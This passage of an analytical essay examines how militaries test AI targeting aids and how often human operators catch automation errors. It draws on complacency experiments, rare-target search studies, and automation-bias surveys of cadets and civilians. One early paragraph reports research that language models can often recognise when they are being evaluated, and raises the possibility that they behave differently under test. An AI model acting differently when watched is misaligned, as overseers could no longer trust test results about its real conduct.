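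Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but it can still fail on unfamiliar images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues asked leading models to count features in pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as the stripes in an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. The models did well on the unaltered logo. On altered images across seven subject areas, their accuracy averaged only 17%, because they tended to give the usual number rather than the number in the picture. Telling them to double-check raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Newer models may do better at this task. The error matters for targeting because an analyst might need the software to correctly describe an altered object, such as a civilian truck with pipes on its roof.

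Language models can also pass a test alone and then do badly when people use them. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that didn't use them. Some users left out important details, and others didn't follow a correct suggestion. Trained targeters would probably do better than these participants, but testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

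A newer difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model, given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, could pick out the test about 83% of the time. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it did, trials without failures would be weak evidence of how it behaves in the field, however many were run.

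### Fewer reviewers, faster approvals

In a memo of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, beyond what the law requires, that made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

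The cut reduced the number of people outside the services who can object that a trial was unrealistic. It did not directly abolish any trials, because the services' own agencies still run operational tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the same office also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, when failures that the trials missed would appear.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the passage of Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. The strategy also argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and set a goal of getting the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release. Although a month is enough to run a large set of automated tests, it is hardly enough to find out how crews work with a model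 over weeks of routine use, when they might stop checking its output.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible-AI work on 14 October 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had delayed the work, and that they were unlikely to hire while the office was being restructured. The Pentagon nevertheless agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges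 Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

This division does not run weapons trials, so its empty posts are weak evidence about the quality of those trials. GAO's survey of ten AI projects is more relevant. KJZZ reports that officials on six of them had identified risks in operational use, and that officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a deployed system, a failure that testing missed can go unnoticed even after it starts causing harm.

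The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. According to its release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials are to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions. They may grant interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. Officials who refuse a request must give written reasons, but the release mentions no such requirement for those who approve one.

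Reusing test data saves time and loses little if the conditions are comparable. But a system that passed its trials at a desert base may meet very different air traffic at a base next to a civilian airport. The release requires a new weapons safety review if a material change creates a new risk, so whether a move triggers a review depends partly on whether officials count a change of surroundings as material.

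### Long trials or early use

Critics sometimes underrate the case for fielding weapons early. While a counter-drone weapon waits for approval, drones can reach the people it would have protected. Hegseth argues that war is changing faster than the process that supports it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). If the enemy changes tactics every few months, even a good two-year trial may test a weapon against tactics the enemy no longer uses. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also finds that software projects that brought users in too late contributed to past military accidents.

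Ukraine has taken this approach furthest. In July 2025, its state-backed defence technology group Brave1 invited foreign companies to send weapons for use at the front. The companies train Ukrainian troops online and get reports on how the weapons performed. Weapons used at the front face Russian jamming that test ranges cannot fully reproduce.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. He said good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. Crews that receive an untested system have to learn its limits by making mistakes with it.

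The two approaches expose different failures:

| Unseen failure mode | Long trials | Early use |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fault in ordinary conditions | Likely to appear if there are enough independent trials | Likely to appear, perhaps in a real attack |
| Fault in conditions that testers didn't think of | Missed | Appears when those conditions occur |
| Fault that a new enemy tactic causes | Missed, unless testers guess the tactic | Appears soon after the enemy adopts it |
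| False or outdated entry in a live database | Missed, unless the trial uses the live data | Appears, but people may not notice |
| Civilian object that the software labels as military | Visible, because testers know what each object is | May never come to light |

The last two rows show the biggest obstacles to learning from use. When a counter-drone weapon misses, the drone hits something and the failure is obvious. When software misidentifies a farm truck as a military one and an operator approves the strike, the wreck may be behind enemy lines with nobody there to examine it. The system's record then shows a successful attack, and engineers who use such records to build the next version could train it to repeat the error.

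Early use is a good way to find obvious failures but not mistaken identifications, which are the errors an operator most needs to catch. An army can reduce the problem by first running new software alongside its existing process, without letting it prompt strikes, and having people check a random sample of its proposals against independent sources. This exposes the software to real data and real enemy behaviour before anyone acts on its proposals, but it can't show how operators will behave once they rely on it.

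## Laboratory experiments on catching a machine's errors

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the machine will err, and so knows how many errors people had a chance to catch. Ordinary weapons trials rarely provide that count. But laboratory experiments are less realistic, because many participants are students or other volunteers, sessions are short, and the machine usually fails far more often than an army would accept.

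### Monitoring a machine that stays the same

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, instruments may now do the detecting, but the old problems of vigilance return when they malfunction. In the best-known test of this, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people in all. An earlier report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives the details of what appears to be one of the two.

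Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 used a simple flight simulation. They steered with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted away from the centre. Normally the software lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. The gauge then reset itself, so someone who missed a failure might never find out.

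For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. In each ten-minute block, it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), leaving two for the person to catch, or nine (56.25%), leaving seven. For the other participants, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in every later block. People whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among people whose software was constant. The 2010 review of complacency experiments gives averages of 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. Both groups had detected most malfunctions when they did the task by hand, and they did equally well at steering and managing fuel, so neither ability nor neglect of the other work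 explains the gap.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. The attitude never settles when the device's performance keeps changing. If this is right, a crew is more likely to miss failures in a targeting system that has performed well in trials and then for months in service, because they will have seen it perform consistently.

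For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the gauge software off, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but did not reach the level of the others.

The experimenters told participants that the gauges were automated and that they should therefore focus on steering and fuel, but also told them to supervise the software. Some of the missed failures may come from people following the instruction to focus on steering and fuel, so Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word "complacency" applies here. The experimenters were surprised that 87.5% and 56.25% reliability gave similar results, but the evidence for this finding is weak. If the participants were evenly divided, the result at each reliability level is based on six people. The experimenters suggest that complacency would also matter with software that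 is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test any such software.

Workload made a large difference to how well people detected failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected them very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. An air-defence operator who also has to handle radio traffic works in conditions closer to those of the three-task version.

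A second study in the 1992 report gives a rougher measure of how much people notice when they don't have to respond. Software took over one of the three tasks and occasionally performed it slightly badly, for example by letting the steering target drift. When asked afterwards what they had seen, participants mentioned 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Some people had probably noticed a deviation but forgotten it by then, so these figures may be too low. The study had only six people for each task.

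### The first failure, and the only one

An operator facing a failure that testing did not show may have seen no recent failures to warn them that the software can fail. The closest match in the laboratory is an experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, in which the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Participants had either a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one along with other work.

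On the simple task, and on the complex task combined with other work, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex task did equally well early and late, possibly because a demanding display holds attention better than a dull one when nothing else competes with it. The simple-task finding also qualifies the 1993 result, because an operator with only one job may still miss a late failure if the job is dull enough.

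These experiments still differ from war because people who agree to monitor a display can guess that something will eventually happen on it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) made the wait for a failure even longer by testing whether people would detect a single one over three sessions while they flew manually and watched several simulated aircraft displays. The 2010 review treats their work as a replication of the complacency effect.

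An experiment with a single failure gets only one yes-or-no result from each person, so it gives an imprecise estimate of how often people miss it. To pool such results, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, combined 25 studies in which pilots in realistic flight simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway, a misplaced runway or a warning light on the panel. Pilots missed 48% of the events that were the first or only one in an experiment, which the paper calls black swans, and 29% of later events.

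The average conceals a difference between looking out of the window and looking at the instruments:

| Where the event appeared | First or only event missed | Later event missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the cockpit displays | 41% | 41% |

The results for cockpit displays may matter more for targeting, because operators work from screens. Pilots missed about two in five of the unexpected events on their instruments, whether or not they had already met one. Wickens and colleagues were somewhat surprised that earlier experience made no difference, and suspect that other differences between the studies offset its effect. The first-failure effect therefore has good support for events in the outside world but much weaker support for events on a display.

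The difference between how often operators catch a first failure and how often they catch later ones would matter for an army with many crews. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a system fails five times in a war. If operators behave like pilots looking out of the window, one crew that met all five failures would catch about 3.6 of them on average, because the first would alert it to the later ones. Five crews that met one failure each would catch 2.5 in total on average, unless news of the first failure reached the others in time. If operators behave like pilots watching their instruments, they would catch about three in both cases.

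There are two more reasons for caution. Most of the events were hazards in the environment rather than machine failures, so they measure how people respond to surprise in general. The first events also came disproportionately from studies in which pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional display of the path to follow. This display draws the eyes down. Pilots using it missed 55% of first events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it, so the display accounts for part of the 50% in the table. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked at a wider set of displays, including head-up displays and graphical routes, and also found that advanced cockpit technology tended to hinder detection. They attribute this to complacency and to cognitive tunnelling, in which one compelling source of information captures a person's attention.

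Wickens (2009), in *The Psychology of Aviation Surprise*, links these misses to change blindness, the failure to notice a visible change when one isn't looking for it. He and his colleagues also built a computer model of where a pilot's eyes go, in which the pilot misses any event the eyes don't reach within 7.5 seconds. The model reproduced six of the observed miss rates to within 14 percentage points. It predicted that pilots who had to watch a new traffic display would miss 52% of surprising events outside, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure. These are predictions for a single pilot, but they suggest that a crew busy with one problem could be especially likely to miss a second.

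Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include real accidents, but gave up because pilots in nearly all the relevant reports had eventually detected the problem. An aircraft that has lost an engine soon handles differently, which alerts the pilot. A mistaken identification on a targeting display may never produce such a sign, so simulator studies that count only timely detections are a better guide to targeting than flight records would be.

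### Targets that hardly ever appear

Psychologists who study visual search have examined rarity more directly than automation researchers have. Their participants look for an object in a cluttered picture and say whether it is there. In most such experiments, it is there about half the time. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a display that somewhat resembles a baggage X-ray. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

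Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep answering "absent" correctly start to give up sooner, and so stop searching before they reach the rare target. Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that people might see the target but have already pressed "absent". To test this, they asked 20 young adults to search 1,400 pictures for tools, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

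| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, without a correction key | Missed, with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, people with the key missed about as many tools as people without it. Almost all of their corrections (94%) turned a miss into a detection, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Even people without the key slowed down on the next picture after missing a tool, as if they knew they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action and may not be a general cause of missed targets.

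The conclusion is a little strong for the evidence. With the key, the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, a real increase could easily fail to reach significance. In later work, Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many rare targets, which is hard to explain if haste is the whole problem. Fleck and Mitroff reply that monitoring their own speed gave people an extra task, and that people may have waited before starting to search instead of searching longer.

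The two explanations have different implications for targeting operators. An operator who clicks "accept" and then realises that the object was a bus can correct the mistake if the system lets them withdraw the approval. Patriot crews can do something similar by aborting a missile in flight. This doesn't help an operator who never saw the bus. The pace of work also matters. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and that a large study found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag. An analyst clicking through a long queue of proposals works at a pace closer to a screener's than a radiologist's.

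Miss rates are much higher when targets are much rarer. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* assessed search performance over millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared in fewer than 0.15% of cases. Players found these ultra-rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of cases.

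The earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses would fall into the ultra-rare group. The game also shows that the rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall rarity of targets. Players regularly found illegal items but still missed the kinds that almost never came up. Similarly, operators who regularly catch a targeting system's familiar mistakes could be poor at catching a new one. Players at least had a list of what to look for, which nobody can supply for an unseen failure mode. On the other hand, missing a knife had no consequences for them outside the game.

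The current explanation of why people miss rare targets fits the threshold calculation given earlier. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that people demand more evidence before they say "present" and also give up sooner. Under that calculation, people should demand more evidence when errors are rare if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. They may be applying a sensible everyday rule in a job where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

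### Simulated targeting tasks

The experiments so far used gauges, runways and toolboxes. Three studies come closer to the work of a targeting operator.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, had people search simulated terrain for military targets through a helmet-mounted display. Cues on the display pointed correctly to some of the targets. The scene sometimes also contained a nuclear device, which was more important than anything else there, but participants had little reason to expect it and the cues never pointed to it. Cues helped people find the expected targets but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device.

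People in this task missed the most dangerous object because correct cues drew their attention elsewhere. An analyst using Maven might overlook an unmarked rocket launcher in the same way, because the software had correctly drawn a box around a nearby truck. A test that scored only the software's boxes would record a success. Yeh and colleagues found that cues interfered less with detecting unmarked objects when the symbols were tied to positions in the landscape than when they were tied to the screen, and less still with a hand-held display, which did not cover the scene.

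Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, studied wrong advice from automated aids. Eighteen people performed a "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which they had to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One kind of aid only organised the relevant information, such as distances. Three others ranked the options, narrowed them down or recommended one. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

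People were faster when the aid was right. With aids that were right 80% of the time, wrong recommendations reduced people's accuracy more than wrong information did. With aids that were right 60% of the time, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. A plausible reason wrong recommendations did more harm at 80% is that someone who has to compare the distances might notice that one looks odd, while someone given a finished recommendation doesn't need to look at them. The paper advises designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or at least a way to inspect the raw data.

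Even the better aid in this experiment was wrong one time in five, so participants had many chances to learn that it was fallible. Operators of a targeting system good enough to pass its trials would have far fewer. If a wrong recommendation does more harm when errors are rarer, the problem would be worse with such a system than in this experiment, but two levels of reliability are too few to establish a trend.

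In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) focuses on time pressure in tasks such as retargeting missiles in flight. She argues that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contrary evidence or not look for it, and that short deadlines make this worse. An operator who doubts a recommendation has to redo the comparison by hand while the missile keeps flying, whereas accepting it takes a second. The paper is more useful for explaining why operators miss errors than for estimating how often operators in general catch them.

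### Whether more automation makes failures costlier

Rovira's result fits a pattern that *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) reported after combining 18 experiments that had varied how much of a task the machine did. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These harms seemed most likely when the machine chose an action rather than only analysing information.

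Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) builds it into models that designers can use to predict how operators will perform, along with the separate effect of rare and unexpected failures, or "black swans". Both effects would apply to a highly automated weapon that fails for the first time in a way no trial exposed.

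Some targeting systems have functions on both sides of the boundary between analysis and action. Maven analyses information when it draws a box around a truck, and moves towards selecting an action when it compares weapons that could strike the truck. Both of Patriot's firing modes are past the boundary, because in each the computer selects an engagement. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches Patriot to automatic for a ballistic missile as trading control to the computer, a more complete handover than sharing the task with it. If Onnasch's account is right, failures after that switch should be the hardest to recover from.

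Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in realistic simulations of nuclear power plant control rooms and did not find it. They argued that a relationship found mostly in simplified tasks may not hold in complex work, where experienced people deal with many systems at once. A control room has dozens of independent indications of what the plant is doing, and its operators have spent years learning how they relate to one another. If the automation of one part fails, operators may be able to detect the failure from indications elsewhere in the plant.

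Several of the researchers behind the original finding replied in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), whose title calls the experiment "no proper test of the lumberjack effect". They objected to the kind of automation that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when the automation fails. They criticised how it assessed operators' grasp of the situation, and noted that the operators' own ratings did support the effect. The experiment may also have had too few participants to detect the effect.

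The reply shows that the lumberjack effect could still exist in control rooms, but not that it does, and the burden of proof is on anyone who applies a result from simple tasks to skilled crews. Targeting has features of both the simple tasks and control-room work. Air-defence crews are trained professionals who work in teams, like control-room operators. But they have seconds where a plant's crew often has minutes, and they have few indications that don't come through the same radar and computer. Jamieson and Skraaning's best explanation for the missing effect depends on operators having other evidence to consult, so it gives little reason to expect that a Patriot crew cut off from outside sources would also avoid the effect.

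### AI aids that are wrong in plausible ways

Most of these experiments are more than 15 years old. The machines in them failed in simple ways, by failing to detect a drifting pointer or recommending a unit that was too far away. Modern AI can give a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one, as when the vision models described earlier reported the usual number of stripes on an altered logo.

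It is also hard to guess where such errors will occur. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at others that seem simpler, such as counting the objects in an image. People usually assume that anyone who can do something hard can also do something easy, and an operator who assumes this of an AI system will check it in the wrong places.

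Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from a language model. Half of the doctors received only correct recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered the second group's score on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

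All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, so knowing in general that these systems make mistakes did not fully protect them. The experiment doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because both groups received AI advice. Errors appeared in half of the cases, so a doctor who spotted one had good reason to distrust the rest. That should have made the other errors easier to catch than a single error among hundreds of good recommendations.

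The effort it takes to reject a machine's suggestion also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Operators of a targeting system would have the same reason to let errors through if approval took one click and rejection took a written explanation. In the experiment, people who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people who liked it, and this attitude predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics.

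Neither experiment included an aid that works well for a long time and then begins to fail without any visible sign. Researchers have started to study such silent failures, but it is still unclear how much reliability an aid has to lose before the person monitoring it reports a problem. For an army, this may be the most important gap in the recent work, because software whose input data slowly go out of date would fail this way.

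### From volunteers to professional crews

Students in these experiments may catch fewer errors than soldiers would, because a trained operator knows what a normal track looks like and may notice that a supposed missile is flying at the speed of a jet. But training doesn't remove the problem. Pilots in flight simulators missed about half of the first unexpected events, and the language model misled doctors.

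The frequency of failures is a bigger concern, because it probably makes operators look better in the laboratory than they would be in service. In the Navy-funded experiment, the more reliable software failed twice every ten minutes, and nobody would field a weapon that failed so often. The search experiments suggest that people miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rarer, so a crew that meets one failure in a year of service may well do worse than a volunteer who meets 12 in an hour.

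Short laboratory sessions could overstate or understate how well crews catch errors. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, and months of correct performance by the system might deepen it. Months of use might also teach a crew where the system tends to go wrong, which volunteers don't have time to learn. This knowledge helps with familiar faults but is less useful when the system fails in a new way.

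Real stakes should make people look harder than they do for the $15 or course credit that Fleck and Mitroff offered. They also make false alarms more serious, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Crews also have more than one member. If two people each missed 48% of first failures independently, both would miss only 23%, but sharing a display and inputs would raise that figure.

For these reasons, no detection rate in this section is a good estimate for a particular crew and weapon. The comparisons within experiments are more likely to carry over. In these, people caught fewer errors when other tasks competed for their attention or when the errors were of a very rare kind. Even these findings carry over only if the people tested pay attention in roughly the same way as the people on duty.

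Running the same experiments on real crews would help, but researchers could test each crew only once, because after the first failure the crew would know what to expect. To measure a detection rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, an army would need almost 100 crews that had never seen the system fail. Even a test with one crew from each of the 60 Patriot fire units in Iraq would have had a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points.

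## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Most of the evidence on military participants comes from surveys and simulations rather than crews on duty, but it helps settle whether people who train for war behave like laboratory volunteers. In one experiment, officer cadets followed a machine's wrong advice less often than civilians did. In another, Israeli military personnel relied less on a machine than on a human analyst. These results only approximate the rate at which people detect a machine's failures, and how closely depends on what the researchers counted.

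### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The cadets did a task from an earlier survey of civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could go by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Each person did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten more rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

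In about eight rounds out of nine, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having had "extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or still going through them. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so even an adviser described as extensively tested was right only about half the time. Participants had no way of knowing this.

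Horowitz and Kahn studied how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it. They scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI, then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after advice from the AI. People with the least experience did so 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people know when to check.

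The curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it doesn't measure over-reliance directly. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experienced people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. A further analysis gives some support to the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose with AI experience, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the experienced end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, and the highest score was 0.86.

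A more basic problem with calling any of this automation bias is that many participants apparently couldn't do the task even without a time limit. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and their scores varied only slightly more than guesses would (a standard deviation of 1.21, against 1.12). If a participant was guessing, the machine's advice could not have replaced their own checking.

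A guesser who thinks the adviser is at all better than a coin toss should change their answer whenever the adviser disagrees. With random advice, that would mean changing half of all answers. Participants changed 23%, which was more than random advice warranted but less than its description justified.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a little extra course credit. They compared the participants with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

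The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by looking. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

These percentages understate how often both groups were misled. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. When Kahn and colleagues ran a statistical model on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, AI experience, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the rates roughly doubled, as expected if half the advice was wrong.

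Even the second pair of rates includes people whose first answer was already wrong. Wrong advice agreed with them, so they had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, when cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%, a rough estimate for people who started out right is possible:

| Rounds counted | Cadets misled | Civilians misled |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
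| Only rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row is the closest to a detection rate, since it shows how often people who had the right answer kept it. Cadets did so an estimated 89% of the time. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because they would have made more mistakes under time pressure than during practice. The cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

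Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more doubtful of it. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing.

The cadets changed their answers less often than civilians did, whether the advice came from a human analyst (6.1% of the time against 11.1%) or an AI (6.5% against 12.1%). Learning about the limits of AI shouldn't make someone ignore a human analyst. A simpler explanation is that the cadets trusted their own judgment because they were better at the task. The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

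The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the pictures of aircraft don't become outdated and that the average person still knows little about AI. The second point is hard to reconcile with the earlier curve, in which even modest experience changed how much people relied on AI. Still, familiarity with chatbots wouldn't explain why cadets also deferred less to human analysts, so the three-year gap seems a smaller problem than the difference in skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets.

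The experiment also measured only one of the two kinds of automation bias, errors of commission but not omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It can't show whether a cadet would miss an enemy aircraft that the AI had failed to mention. Misses of this kind occurred in the earlier simulated searches for targets.

Participants also gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first and may never form a separate opinion of what is inside it. The cadets' error rate would probably have been higher if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment did not test this.

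### The weak evidence that cadets reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

These figures are too high to include only real rejections of advice. If about half of the advice was correct, rejecting correct advice in 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets turned down roughly nine out of every ten correct recommendations. The coding probably counted anyone who kept their first answer, so a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and then got the same answer from the AI would count as averse to algorithms.

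Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. If the measure also includes people who agreed with the system, it shows very little about aversion. The similar results for cadets and civilians could hide a real difference, and the comparison with automation bias compares a broad category with a narrow one. The finding on wrong advice avoids this problem, because a person who changes a right answer to a wrong one has clearly followed the machine.

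### What "extensively tested" is worth

The cadets changed their answers more often when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they believed that testing was still under way (4.6%). Among civilians of the same age, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust, because the cadets responded more to evidence of reliability than to whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

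The ratio of these rates is safer to use than the rates themselves, which combine results for AI and human advisers and for right and wrong advice. The rates also don't fit with the overall rate of 14% that the paper gives elsewhere for cadets. The larger survey gives some support for the effect of the description, because a description of extensive testing raised the rate of changes after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points.

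In the larger survey, the description had little effect on people with below-average trust in AI and mattered more to those who already trusted it. It also mattered to people who were good at the task. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for an extensively tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those with low scores changed at about the same rate for both. The cadets' response to testing may therefore be another result of their skill, since people who can do a task have a reason to ask whether an adviser can do it better.

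The cadets based their trust on the survey's description of the adviser's testing, but the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested. Asking about testing is sensible, but in this experiment the answer did not help them judge the adviser's accuracy. If a person is right 77% of the time and gets random advice, the advice is wrong in 77% of the cases where the two disagree. If the cadets' first answers were that accurate, most of the extra changes that the description prompted would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

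Operators face the same situation when a system that really did well in testing is used in conditions that the tests left out. Suppose that an AI adviser is right 95% of the time in tested conditions, a cadet is right 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the cadet should defer to the adviser whenever it is the more accurate of the two. Deferring works well in tested conditions, because the adviser is right in 85% of their disagreements.

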